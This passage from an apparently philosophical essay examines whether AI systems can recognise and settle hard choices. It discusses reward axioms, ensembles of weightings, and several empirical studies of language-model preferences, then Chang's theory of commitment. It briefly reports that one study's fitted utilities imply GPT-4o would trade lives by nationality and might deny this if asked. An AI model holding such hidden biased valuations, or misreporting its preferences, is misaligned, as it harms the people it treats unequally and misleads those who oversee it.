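3. **Independence:** an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a chance of an apple to the same chance of a banana, if the alternative outcome is the same in both gambles.
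4. **Continuity:** if a banana ranks between an apple and a piece of chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same event before two sequences multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that event.

The fifth axiom matters because a reward in this theorem depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case from earlier research that amounts to a robot passing through two rooms, where it must turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. Suppose each of the four possible turns earns a fixed reward. The two acceptable plans together use each turn once, and so do the two unacceptable plans, so both pairs have the same total reward. The acceptable plans therefore cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The problem disappears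 if the robot can remember its first turn.

Preferences that satisfy the first four axioms always have a reward function, though it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Completeness is one of those four axioms, so letting the reward depend on the past doesn't help with a hard choice. Bowling and colleagues cite Chang's discussion of justice and mercy as values that may not be comparable, and the economist Robert Aumann's 1962 work on utility theory without Completeness.

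*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that rewards cannot encode goals that allow incomparability, and recommends openness to other ways of describing goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list several such ways that can express more than a standard reward, including constraints that a solution must meet and strict priorities between objectives.

But being able to express more is not enough. A system that gives the first objective strict priority picks A over B because 8 is more than 4, and would do so even if B's second score were a million. This violates Continuity, but the system still ranks every pair of options.

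A constraint can break Independence instead. For example, a system that must maximise the first objective while keeping the average score on the second at 5 or more chooses B over A, because A scores only 3 on the second. If each option is then mixed, at even odds, with an option that scores 2 on the first objective and 8 on the second, the gamble with A averages 5 and 5.5, and the gamble with B averages 3 and 7. Both gambles meet the constraint, so the system now prefers the one with A. Its preferences are unusual, but neither choice is hard for it, and a system has to give up Completeness to represent a hard choice.

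### The Identification Problem

Wang bases his Identification Problem on the limits of both single scores and Pareto fronts. He treats language models separately because they generate text rather than score real options.

Engineers can measure a system's indecision by how evenly it spreads its probabilities over possible actions, but an even spread does not show that a choice is hard. A system that gives Lisbon and Barcelona 50 per cent each may lack information, or the two cities may be equally good by its standards.

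Wang thinks the failure causes three difficulties for alignment, the effort to make AI behave in line with human intentions and values. One, which he calls the blockage problem, can arise when designers want a system to value both efficiency and fairness but no exact weighting of the two is correct. Even if every expert in ethics agreed about the values and knew all the facts, they might find several weightings acceptable and none uniquely right. A system with a single score would still have to use one of them. Pure utilitarians, and people who rank their principles in strict order, may avoid this problem because their theories supposedly rank everything.

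The untrustworthiness problem concerns how people respond to such a system. If Sartre's student had formed a preference easily, we would think something was wrong with him. Wang expects people to be similarly suspicious of a machine that never finds a choice hard. This is a thought experiment rather than evidence about users, and people have long let simpler software choose for them. Wang acknowledges this and does not fault AI merely for differing from humans. He thinks the problem is more pressing with AI systems because they are often more general than older software and less closely supervised.

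The unreliability problem arises when machines learn values from people's choices. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after deliberation. The booking looks the same in each case. Researchers could offer an answer marked "incommensurable", but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish it from "equal" or "not sure". Experts might be able to, but they would not represent the public. The sorting program described above is therefore difficult to train, because nobody has a reliable supply of correct labels.

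Wang agrees with Goodman and Chang that current designs overlook hard choices, but criticises their arguments. He says neither makes clear which AI systems they mean or discusses advanced language models, though Goodman wrote before ChatGPT. He adds that neither explains why a machine must recognise hard choices to serve people well. Both also explain hard choices through reasons for action, while Wang thinks no existing machine responds to reasons. This last criticism has limited force against Goodman's argument, because its central claim is about what numbers can represent.

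Wang also criticises both for offering no constructive solution. Chang does recommend that a machine stop and wait for a person when it faces a hard choice, but the machine can do this only if it can recognise one. Wang adds that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous.

### An ensemble of weightings

Wang proposes using several scoring models with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the system prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the system is indifferent. If different models score different options highest, it reports a hard choice. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of hard choices as conflicts between permissible rankings, with each model representing one ranking.

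Four models with weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the first objective are enough to try the idea on A and B:

| Weight on first objective | B (4, 6) | A (8, 3) | A improved to (8.2, 3) | A improved to (12, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.56 | 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.12 | 8.4 |

With the original scores, two models rank B above A and two rank A above B. The small improvement to A changes none of these rankings, although all four models rank the improved A above the original. When A's first score reaches 12, every model ranks A above B. The ensemble therefore passes the small improvement test, which any one score used alone fails, and it also identifies an easy choice.

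Each of the four models is an ordinary weighted sum, and checking whether they agree takes one more simple calculation. The limit that Goodman and Wang identify therefore applies to designs that reduce the options to one score or stop at a Pareto front, not to computation in general. Wang calls the Identification Problem potentially solvable, though he offers the ensemble as a concept and has not tested it in practice.

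The ensemble has its own weakness, because its result depends on which weights the designers allow. If they dropped the models at 0.3 and 0.4, the remaining two would favour A from the start and the choice would no longer count as hard. The designers make a value judgement before the machine begins when they decide that every weight from 0.3 to 0.6 is reasonable and 0.2 is not.

The ensemble also draws an exact boundary, since the choice stops being hard as soon as A's first score passes 11. Broome found this kind of precision not credible. Designers could soften the boundary by reporting how many models favour each option. At a first score of 10, for instance, three of the four favour A.

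The ensemble is also poor at recognising equality. With two objectives, models that use different weights can all return a tie only if the options have identical scores on both objectives. For the shopper who is indifferent between two different baskets of fruit, a model with exactly the right weight would return a tie, but the others would not, so the ensemble would wrongly report a hard choice.

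The calculation also cannot distinguish a hard choice from doubt about the right weights. Robust optimisation, an established engineering method, also considers a range of weights, but it typically chooses the option with the best worst case. For weights between 0.3 and 0.6, A's lowest total is 4.5 and B's is 4.8, so this method would choose B. Wang explains that robust optimisation assumes there is one correct but unknown set of weights, whereas his ensemble assumes that no single set is correct. That difference lies in how people interpret the weights, so an epistemicist could use the same four models and read their disagreement as a sign of ignorance.

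### Objectives that leave some pairs unranked

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, also argues against complete rankings, but he starts from conflicts between moral principles. He is concerned with systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as autonomous weapons and medical software. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible principles. One such proof uses four principles, which lead round in a circle:

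1. Start with a population whose members all have excellent lives. Making them slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living does not make things worse.
2. If enough people have been added, an equal population of the same size, with everyone slightly above that low level, is at least as good.
3. Making everyone in this equal population slightly happier is an improvement.
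4. However large that population is, its lives are still barely worth living, so the original population is at least as good.

Together, these steps imply that the original population is better than itself. A system with a complete ranking must therefore violate at least one of the principles.

Eckersley proposes letting the system leave some pairs unranked. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in a circle of this kind must then be uncertain. If only one were uncertain, the other three would form a chain that settled it by transitivity.

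The system could instead assign each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each one must add up to at least 100 per cent. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be 25 per cent or higher. For a circle of n principles, the minimum is 1/n.

These results do not prove that any options are incommensurable. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, which lets them keep a complete ranking. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build one such answer into a powerful system while moral uncertainty is high and there is no political agreement. An epistemicist can accept this argument for caution. Eckersley acknowledges that the version with probabilities is compatible with a correct ranking that nobody yet knows.

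A system that leaves options unranked still has to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities: do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research that might break the tie. He thinks none is ideal. Doing nothing may be the worst choice for a moving car or a doctor with one ventilator. Treating the options as equal repeats the original mistake, because the slightest improvement to one option would then determine the choice.

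Choosing at random also exposes an ensemble to the money pump. It may trade A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A, because the models disagree both times. To avoid this, the system can record the options it has turned down and follow the rule that protected the lawyer.

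## How language models handle conflicts of value

If someone asks a language model whether Sartre's student should leave for England, it can argue both sides, call the choice hard and decline to rank the options. It therefore seems to escape the argument against optimisers, which can return only a winner, a tie or a list. Wang doubts this because he thinks a language model merely plays the part of someone choosing, and that its training has already traded the values off against each other.

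### Role-play and real choices

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, adds one to the text and repeats. Wang argues that a model asked to choose between a trip to Lisbon and one to Barcelona is role-playing a decision-maker. Eating good seafood and saving money are not its objectives, and its inner workings are so hard to interpret that nobody can confidently say it weighs them at all. A traveller who follows its verdict is using the model as an adviser. Wang extends the argument to models that act as agents, because they generate actions in the same way as text.

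Part of this argument would also rule out a self-driving car's planning software, which Wang treats as a decision-maker even though the car doesn't want a comfortable ride. The lack of such a wish therefore cannot by itself disqualify a language model. The remaining difference is that the planner compares paths through the world, while the model compares pieces of text. That difference matters less when the text is an instruction to buy a ticket and another program carries it out.

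Language models can also supply the scores that other software maximises. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) examined a method in which an agent asks a model how much a person would pay for various items, estimates a utility function from the answers and acts on it. They tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The model's answers determine what such an agent maximises, whether or not the model was role-playing when it gave them.

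Researchers have also tested whether models act on the preferences they express. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) offered models outcomes they had ranked highly in return for better work on realistic tasks. Directly urging a model to do well could change the quality of its work. But the paper concludes that preferences shown in forced choices are not evidence of what motivates a model elsewhere, which supports Wang's suspicion about questionnaires.

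Other experiments measure what a model does rather than what it says it prefers. In one from *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), a model told only "You are an AI agent reading letters" sometimes passed up the option that would have made it more productive. But the experimenters acknowledge that when they attached coins to the options, models may simply have been choosing between high and low payouts, not giving up coins for content they preferred. It is less natural to describe a model as role-playing when it acts in an environment than when it answers questions, but its actions do not show what, if anything, it is weighing.

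### What training does to a conflict of values

Developers commonly train chat models with a reward model, which learns from comparisons between answers and gives each answer a number. A standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, says that the chance of raters preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores. If three-quarters of raters prefer the first answer, its score is about 1.1 higher. If the raters split evenly, the scores are equal. The formula gives this result whether the raters thought the answers equally good, were unsure, disagreed with each other or found the answers impossible to rank.

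Wang concludes that training settles the trade-offs by scalarisation before anyone asks the model a question. He applies this conclusion to DeepSeek's efforts to balance accuracy with other goals in its R1 model, and to "constitutional AI", in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles.

The reward model used in training scores a language model's answers, not the options those answers discuss. It can give its highest score to the answer "Neither course is better," so training does not prevent a model from calling a choice hard. But training does make that statement difficult to interpret, since the model may produce it only because raters liked answers of that kind.

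### Forced choices and completeness

The main evidence that language models have orderly preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models, asked each model which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the two outcomes in reverse order.

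They turned the answers into utilities by giving each outcome an average value and a spread, as if its value varied a little each time the model considered it. The probability that the model prefers one outcome to another depends on the gap between their averages relative to their combined spread. For example, if both outcomes have a spread of 1 and the first has an average 1 higher, the model should choose the first about 76 per cent of the time.

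Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more decisive answers, and that utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted those choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities also implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model might deny this preference if asked directly.

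These results provide little evidence about Completeness in the sense that matters for hard choices. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in for it, but an agent can be indifferent between every pair of outcomes and still have complete preferences. They acknowledge that an agent might have gaps in its preferences, yet their prompt gave models no way to report one. The fitting method also treats an even split in a model's answers as a sign that the two outcomes have the same average value. They found only that larger models answer more consistently when they have to answer.

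A still simpler possible cause of an even split is the order of the options. A model that always chooses the first option will choose each option exactly half the time if the experimenter reverses the order in half the trials. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found near-perfect completeness for most models in choices between investment portfolios, but all but one of the open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, favoured the first portfolio listed to some degree. Adding a third, strictly worse portfolio also shifted the models' choices between the original two, which should not happen if their rankings are stable.

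### Letting a model decline to rank

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy. As well as choosing one value over another, the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, between 48 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral, which forced choices had hidden.

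They then compared each model's ranking of the values with its choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. For Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could stay neutral on the abstract questions, because the remaining answers reflected firmer preferences. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did so too often to produce a stable ranking, and correlations fell to around zero or below.

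"Depends" is a sensible reply to a general question about truthfulness and privacy, since the answer may depend on who wants to know what. It is more informative as a reply to a detailed dilemma, but it could still mean that a relevant fact is missing, or that the model habitually gives neutral answers. One small Mistral model gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas, while Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, replied "Equal Preference" about 70 per cent of the time. Neither "Depends" nor "Equal Preference" distinguishes a hard choice from a tie or from ignorance.

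Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by supplying the preferences they asked about, so that logic determined the correct answer. If a person ranks four items from a (best) to d (worst), the ranking does not show whether she prefers a and d together or b and c together, because the first pair contains her favourite and the second avoids her least favourite. On almost every comparison of this kind, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B chose the bundle with the better top item. They did so even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20.

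The models made different mistakes when Hosseini and colleagues listed only some of a person's comparisons between single items. Claude and Gemini tended to give a ranking that the list did not support, while GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often declared two items incomparable even when a chain of stated preferences connected them. Offering "not enough information" as a multiple-choice answer helped Gemini but led Claude to choose it even when the list determined the answer. A model's report that the list doesn't settle a comparison may therefore be correct, or the model may have missed a connection between the stated preferences.

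This experiment concerns other people's preferences, not the models' own values, but an assistant needs to handle such preferences when it acts for someone like the lawyer with the clarinet. If it fills the gap in her preferences with its own rule, it will treat her hard choice as settled.

### What an improvement can reveal

Suppose a model chooses A in half of many trials and B in the other half. Follow-up questions can narrow down the reason:

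| Possible reason for the even split | Follow-up | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours one position | Reverse the order | The same position wins, whichever option is there |
| The model reacts to wording | Rephrase the question | The split changes |
| The model lacks a relevant fact | Supply the fact | One option may start to win |
| The options are equally good to it | Improve A slightly | The improved A wins |
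| The options are incommensurable to it | Improve A slightly | The split remains |

The last two rows are the small improvement test. A researcher using it would also have to check that the model reliably prefers the improved A to the original, since otherwise the model may not have detected the improvement. Checking an improved B against the original B in the same way would guard against erratic answers about B. Nobody appears to have run this full test on language models.

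The closest experiment is by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), who set out in *Incoherent Values?* to challenge Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale. They took 100 of that study's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, which might range from a poor generator to an excellent one. They then asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 fixed rival outcomes, repeating each question 20 times and reversing the order of the options in half of them. Against the same rival, a coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

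On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences met that standard. Yet when choosing between two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. They could recognise an improvement, but their choices did not reliably reflect it when they compared the improved outcome with a different one.

Scores did not rise consistently with model size either. The smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25 per cent, the middle one 54 and the largest 41. Letting them reason before answering raised these scores to 58, 74 and 59. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. The newest models in these experiments came out in spring 2026, so later ones may behave differently.

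Ajayi and colleagues use a strict standard, because one changed answer in 20 can make a whole sequence fail. A curve without reversals fitted the results closely on average, which suggests that many of the reversals were small. The models scored worst on personal freedom and religion, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training texts contain conflicting views on these subjects. But only three of the 100 sets concerned personal freedom and only one concerned religion, so comparisons with these subjects rest on very little material.

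The scoring has a more basic limitation for hard choices. A model that split its answers exactly evenly at all seven levels, as it might if improvements did not settle the matter, would count as coherent, but it would usually count as incoherent if its answers varied by chance around that even split. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80 per cent with reasoning, but its average results hardly changed from the worst version to the best. The models usually favoured one option strongly, so firm preferences are a likelier explanation than hard choices.

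Wang thinks such experiments cannot succeed even in principle, because choices alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This claim is too strong for equality, because the small improvement test, which Wang himself uses to explain incommensurability, is used to find a pattern of choices that equality would not produce. He is right about uncertainty, because doubt about the right weights could produce the same pattern, including in his own ensemble.

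### Several rankings in one model

Averaging can make consistent rankings look inconsistent. Suppose a model draws equally often on three rankings: X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X, and Z > X > Y. Each ranking is consistent, but the model will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described the same paradox in voting.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the preferences of seven open-weight models. One task used characters from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B showed circular preferences in this task. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

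Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model's choices follow one ranking with random noise, and it chooses X over Y 70 per cent of the time and Y over Z 80 per cent, it should choose X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model broke this rule more than chance would explain on each task, even when they held the wording and order fixed. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues finding few cycles, because a model that chooses X over Z 60 per cent of the time breaks the rule without completing a cycle.

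A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the language models' remaining choices better than one with a single ranking. For the car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from one for Google's Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Human answers also combined several rankings. One, covering 59 per cent of comparisons, favoured children and pregnant women, and another, covering 26 per cent, favoured doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled that of the human majority.

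A model's several rankings resemble Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of hard choices, in which each ranking is one permissible way to weigh the values, but they can also be a sign of confusion. Many of the models also had several rankings for the populations of American cities, where only one ranking is correct. Denver is nineteenth, but DeepSeek-R1 put it third in some of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. A ranking also doesn't become permissible because a model, or a quarter of people's answers, follows it.

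Unlike Wang's ensemble, the model would not report conflicts between the rankings, even if all of them were permissible. A chatbot that uses one ranking at a time can give two users firm but opposite answers without either user learning that there was a conflict. Chawla and colleagues have not confirmed the rankings by examining the models' reasoning or internal workings, and they say that related errors across questions could produce similar results.

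### Written guidance on weighing values

Developers also tell their models how to handle conflicts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies largely on judgement rather than a formula to weigh competing values. This avoids naming one exact weighting as correct, but it means the weighing depends on the model's training and how it responds in each case.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when written principles conflict. They generated more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a manager with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. They collected answers from twelve models and used another model to score how strongly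 each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6.

In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models differed substantially on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The top priority tended to be ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Google's Gemini models, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok. These differences between models don't show that any single model is undecided, since each could have a firm ranking of its own.

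Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the company's published Model Spec, using three models as judges. By majority vote, the judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7 per cent of the cases where the models disagreed least and 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. If five very different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer, and the researchers did find contradictory principles in the document.

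In other cases, very different answers all passed the compliance check. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a gap, because the guidance does not specify which answer is best. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, it might be correct to permit several answers and call none of them best. A compliance check cannot show which description fits, because guidance can leave several answers open by design or by oversight.

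Maarten Buyl and colleagues study the discretion that remains in alignment when principles conflict. Wang objects that a choice is not necessarily hard just because principles conflict or because the options lie on the same Pareto front. Guidance that requires judgement whenever principles conflict will therefore require it in many easy cases too.

Judgement is also hard to check. The three judges in Zhang and colleagues' study read the same specification and answers, but any two agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, often because they interpreted the principles differently.

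An explicit ranking would be easier to check, but a model may not follow it. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its instructions and gave it the dilemmas again. The models' choices rarely moved closer to their rankings and often moved further away, as the Claude models' choices consistently did. But prompts influence a model less than training does, so a ranking might have more effect if developers trained a model on it.

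## Whether commitment can settle a hard choice

A machine that recognised a hard choice would still have to make it, as a person would. If neither law nor music is the better career for the lawyer with the clarinet, she cannot work out which to take by studying them further. Chang thinks that the lawyer can settle the choice by committing to one career, and that no machine can do the same.

### Committing and drifting

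The lawyer starts with reasons that do not depend on her will. Law offers security, and music offers fulfilment. *Hard Choices* calls these given reasons. In a hard choice they are on a par, so they do not favour either option overall.

Chang holds that the lawyer then has two rational responses. One is to commit, by putting herself behind some feature of an option, such as the fulfilment that music offers. This creates what Chang calls a will-based reason, whose source is her own will. Fulfilment was already a given reason to choose music, and her commitment makes it a second, will-based reason as well. Together, these reasons can give her most reason to become a musician. Someone else with the same two offers could commit to security and have most reason to become a lawyer.

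The other response is to drift. A drifter takes the law job because it is the easiest path or will please her parents, without committing herself to anything it offers. Chang considers drifting rational, since the given reasons do not count against either career. She also thinks it is common, and says "law schools are populated with drifters". But in *Ruth Chang*, an interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she said that merely drifting "would be a shame".

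Commitment is most familiar from personal relationships. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) describes Harry, who is $50 short for a Broadway ticket. You have no particular reason to give him the money if he is the barista you chat with every morning, but you may well have one if he is the partner you have committed to, and perhaps even a reason to give him a kidney. Chang argues that the commitment explains these extra reasons. It cannot simply be a belief that Harry is wonderful, because other people could have the same evidence for that belief without being committed to him. She also rejects explanations based on desires, emotions or plans, and concludes that the core of a commitment is willing something to be a reason.

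Commitment need not happen at a definite moment of decision. After living with Harry for several years, you may have built so many plans around him that you have committed to him without noticing.

### Picking, predicting and promising

Commitment is supposed to change the balance of a person's reasons, whereas picking leaves it as it was. A shopper who picks one of two identical tins of soup has no more reason to take that tin than the other, either before or after picking it.

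A prediction does not change the balance either. The lawyer may expect, from what she knows of her habits, that she will end up in law. That prediction will be false if she becomes a musician, but it gives her no reason to choose law. Cheng (2025) reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* that Chang applies this distinction between predicting and committing to machines. Software might predict how a person would commit, but if the person never commits, the machine's values will differ from the person's.

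Promises create reasons, but you cannot promise to love someone who doesn't know you are promising. Chang notes that you could, however, "somewhat creepily" commit to Brad Pitt while alone in your living room. She also thinks promises create reasons only indirectly, by triggering a general reason people already have to do whatever they promise. A commitment needs no such general reason behind it, because the willing is itself the source of the reason.

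A commitment is also easier to abandon. You can withdraw it a moment later if you can no longer stand behind it, though you may still have obligations you took on in the meantime, such as alimony after a marriage. The rule that protected the lawyer from the money pump, by contrast, tied her later choices to her earlier ones. Chang, in *Selected Publications*, even argues that hard choices rationally permit a series of decisions that leaves a person worse off than she could have been. In her view, part of the point of hard choices is to let people change direction even if they end up worse off.

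### Tossing a coin

According to Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, a coin toss is "intrinsically" permissible if the way the options relate to each other allows it. Other considerations, such as saving time, can only make it permissible extrinsically. Combined with the responses she describes in *Hard Choices*, this gives the following scheme:

| How the options relate | Fitting response | Is a coin toss intrinsically permissible? |
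|---|---|---|
| One is better | Choose it | No |
| Equally good | Pick either | Yes |
| Incomparable | Plump for either | Yes |
| Uncertain or indeterminate | Select either | Yes |
| On a par | Commit or drift | No |

Plumping means selecting arbitrarily when reasons give no guidance at all, whereas in picking, reasons have already shown that either option will do.

The entry for uncertainty is too broad. A doctor who thinks one drug is 90 per cent likely to be the better one is uncertain, but should not toss a coin. Chang compares uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes, but that comparison fits only someone who has no idea which option is better.

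Chang's claim about hard choices is plausible for the lawyer. If she chooses law by flipping a coin, she may still wonder which life she wants to stand behind. Chang calls the question that an arbitrary choice leaves open a "resolutional remainder", and argues that vague cases do not have one. Once a researcher stipulates that "bald" means having fewer than 10,000 hairs, there is nothing more to settle about who is bald.

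The choice between Lisbon and Barcelona is more awkward for Chang. Suppose a traveller tosses a coin, goes to Lisbon and has a good holiday. Wang sees nothing wrong with this, but he expects Chang to say that something still counts against the toss. Her examples suggest that he is right about her view. She says that choosing a hairstyle or a toaster can be a hard choice, and Cherwell describes choosing between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream as a case where simply tossing a coin does not seem right.

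Chang could reply that the toss saves the traveller an evening of comparing hotels, which is an extrinsic ground for tossing. But suppose the traveller has a free evening, enjoys comparing hotels and tosses the coin anyway. It is still hard to say what she did wrong. She missed a chance to become someone who puts architecture before cheap meals, and Chang might call that a shame. Yet Chang permits drifting, such as going to Lisbon because it was the easiest booking to make, and it is unclear why tossing a coin should not be permissible too.

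### The argument about machines

The argument that machines cannot settle hard choices has three premises:

1. Only commitment can settle a hard choice.
2. Commitment is an exercise of rational agency.
3. Machines lack that agency.

To "settle" a choice here means to make one option better supported than the other. Someone who drifts into an option has chosen, but the options remain on a par. The second premise depends on an unusual view of agency. Most philosophers think a rational agent recognises reasons and responds to them. *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (Chang, 2021) argues that creating reasons is also central to rational agency.

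Chang's case for the third premise combines two claims. First, in the interview with Cherwell, she compares AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Their choices need not be bad, but the child becomes the person her parents wanted and gives up some of her own agency. The comparison shows that nobody else can commit on the child's behalf, but it doesn't show that machines are special, since the parents are rational agents and can't do it either. Chang's second claim is that machines cannot commit at all. Cheng reports her view that settling hard choices by commitment is "something that machines can never replicate".

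Laitinen and Sahlgren argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that robots have no normative powers, which are abilities to create reasons or duties by deciding something. A person uses one when she signs a contract, and a committee uses one when it passes a binding motion. In their view, robots lack these powers because they have no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others should respect.

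They also doubt that people can supply the missing commitment. Designers could program a robot always to choose P over R, but then the robot would never face a hard choice between them. The designers may also lack the authority to commit for anyone else. Someone who rigs a voting machine has power over the election but does not exercise the voters' power to decide it. Users have the authority to commit for themselves, but a robot that acts independently is not carrying out its user's choice. If it telephones the user whenever it faces a hard choice, it is no longer fully autonomous.

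Laitinen and Sahlgren add that a commitment can create new hard choices. The earlier ensemble of four weightings shows how. Option A scored 8 and 3 on the two objectives, B scored 4 and 6, and the models disagreed about which was better. Suppose that a commitment to A adds one point to its total, and that an improved version of B, scoring 4 and 10, later becomes available:

| Weight on first objective | A | A with commitment | B | Improved B |
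|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

The extra point settles the original choice, because A now beats B at every weight. But it also makes the easy choice between A and the improved B hard. The improved B would beat A at every weight without the commitment, but with it, A wins at 0.6 and loses at the other weights.

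This result depends on how commitment works. If committing to A means discarding the weights 0.3 and 0.4, no easy choice becomes hard, because models that agreed will still agree after some are removed. If a will-based reason counts only while the given reasons are on a par, the improved B wins.

Wang's Resolution Problem leads to a similar conclusion about machines without relying on Chang's theory of reasons. Software can easily select an option by tossing a virtual coin or applying a single weighting, but Wang does not count this as resolving the choice, because the agent itself has to change. Sartre's student would remake himself if he decided to fight after deliberating, but not if he tossed a coin.

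People can settle a hard choice by reconsidering their aims and priorities. A machine would have to revise its own objectives, and Wang knows of no method that lets it do so as people do. Some programs, including those that learn how to learn, can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but people write the higher-level rules that govern those changes, for human purposes. Wang treats the lack of a method as a fact about current technology and admits that it is hard to prove that none exists.

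### Can willing create a reason?

If people can create reasons by willing them, they might seem able to create a reason for anything. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, objects that a decision could then make an unjustified action mandatory. For example, a man with no good reason to rob a bank could acquire one by deciding to rob it.

Chang answers in *Hard Choices* that given reasons limit what the will can do. A will-based reason can settle a choice when the given reasons are on a par, but the given reasons for robbing a bank and for going home are not on a par. Elsewhere she accepts that a person can commit to serial murder, but on her account this presumably would not make murder the better supported option. She criticises followers of Kant who treat the will as the only source of practical reasons, because they struggle to explain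 why people cannot create reasons to maim and murder by willing them.

This deals with the bank robber but does not explain how the lawyer's willing can create a reason for music. Chang compares willing something to be a reason with stipulating what a word means, since anyone who does either presupposes that it can succeed. But someone who casts a spell also presupposes that spells can work. Chang mentions brain studies that found different activity when people followed external reasons than when they followed something internal, but this difference could exist even if willing created no reasons. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that these powers "seem mysterious" and proposes a metaphysical explanation of them.

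Broome has a less mysterious account of why decisions matter. Intentions help people manage their lives because people have to keep their intentions consistent. If the lawyer intends to be a musician and believes that she must audition, she should either intend to audition or give up the plan. Her intention does not give her a reason to be a musician. Broome's account explains how she can stick to a career after choosing it. It explains less well why your partner's needs give you stronger reasons than the barista's, although your history with your partner may account for some of the difference.

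Commitment may also seem as arbitrary as a coin toss, since the given reasons do not determine which career the lawyer should commit to. Chang accepts that reasons need not compel a commitment, and values the freedom this leaves. But she holds that committing to music gives the lawyer more reason to choose it, which a coin toss would not do.

If Broome is right, people deal with hard choices by forming intentions and keeping to them, without creating reasons. Then either the first premise would be false or people could not settle hard choices either. In both cases, machines would not lack anything that people have, at least when it comes to creating reasons.

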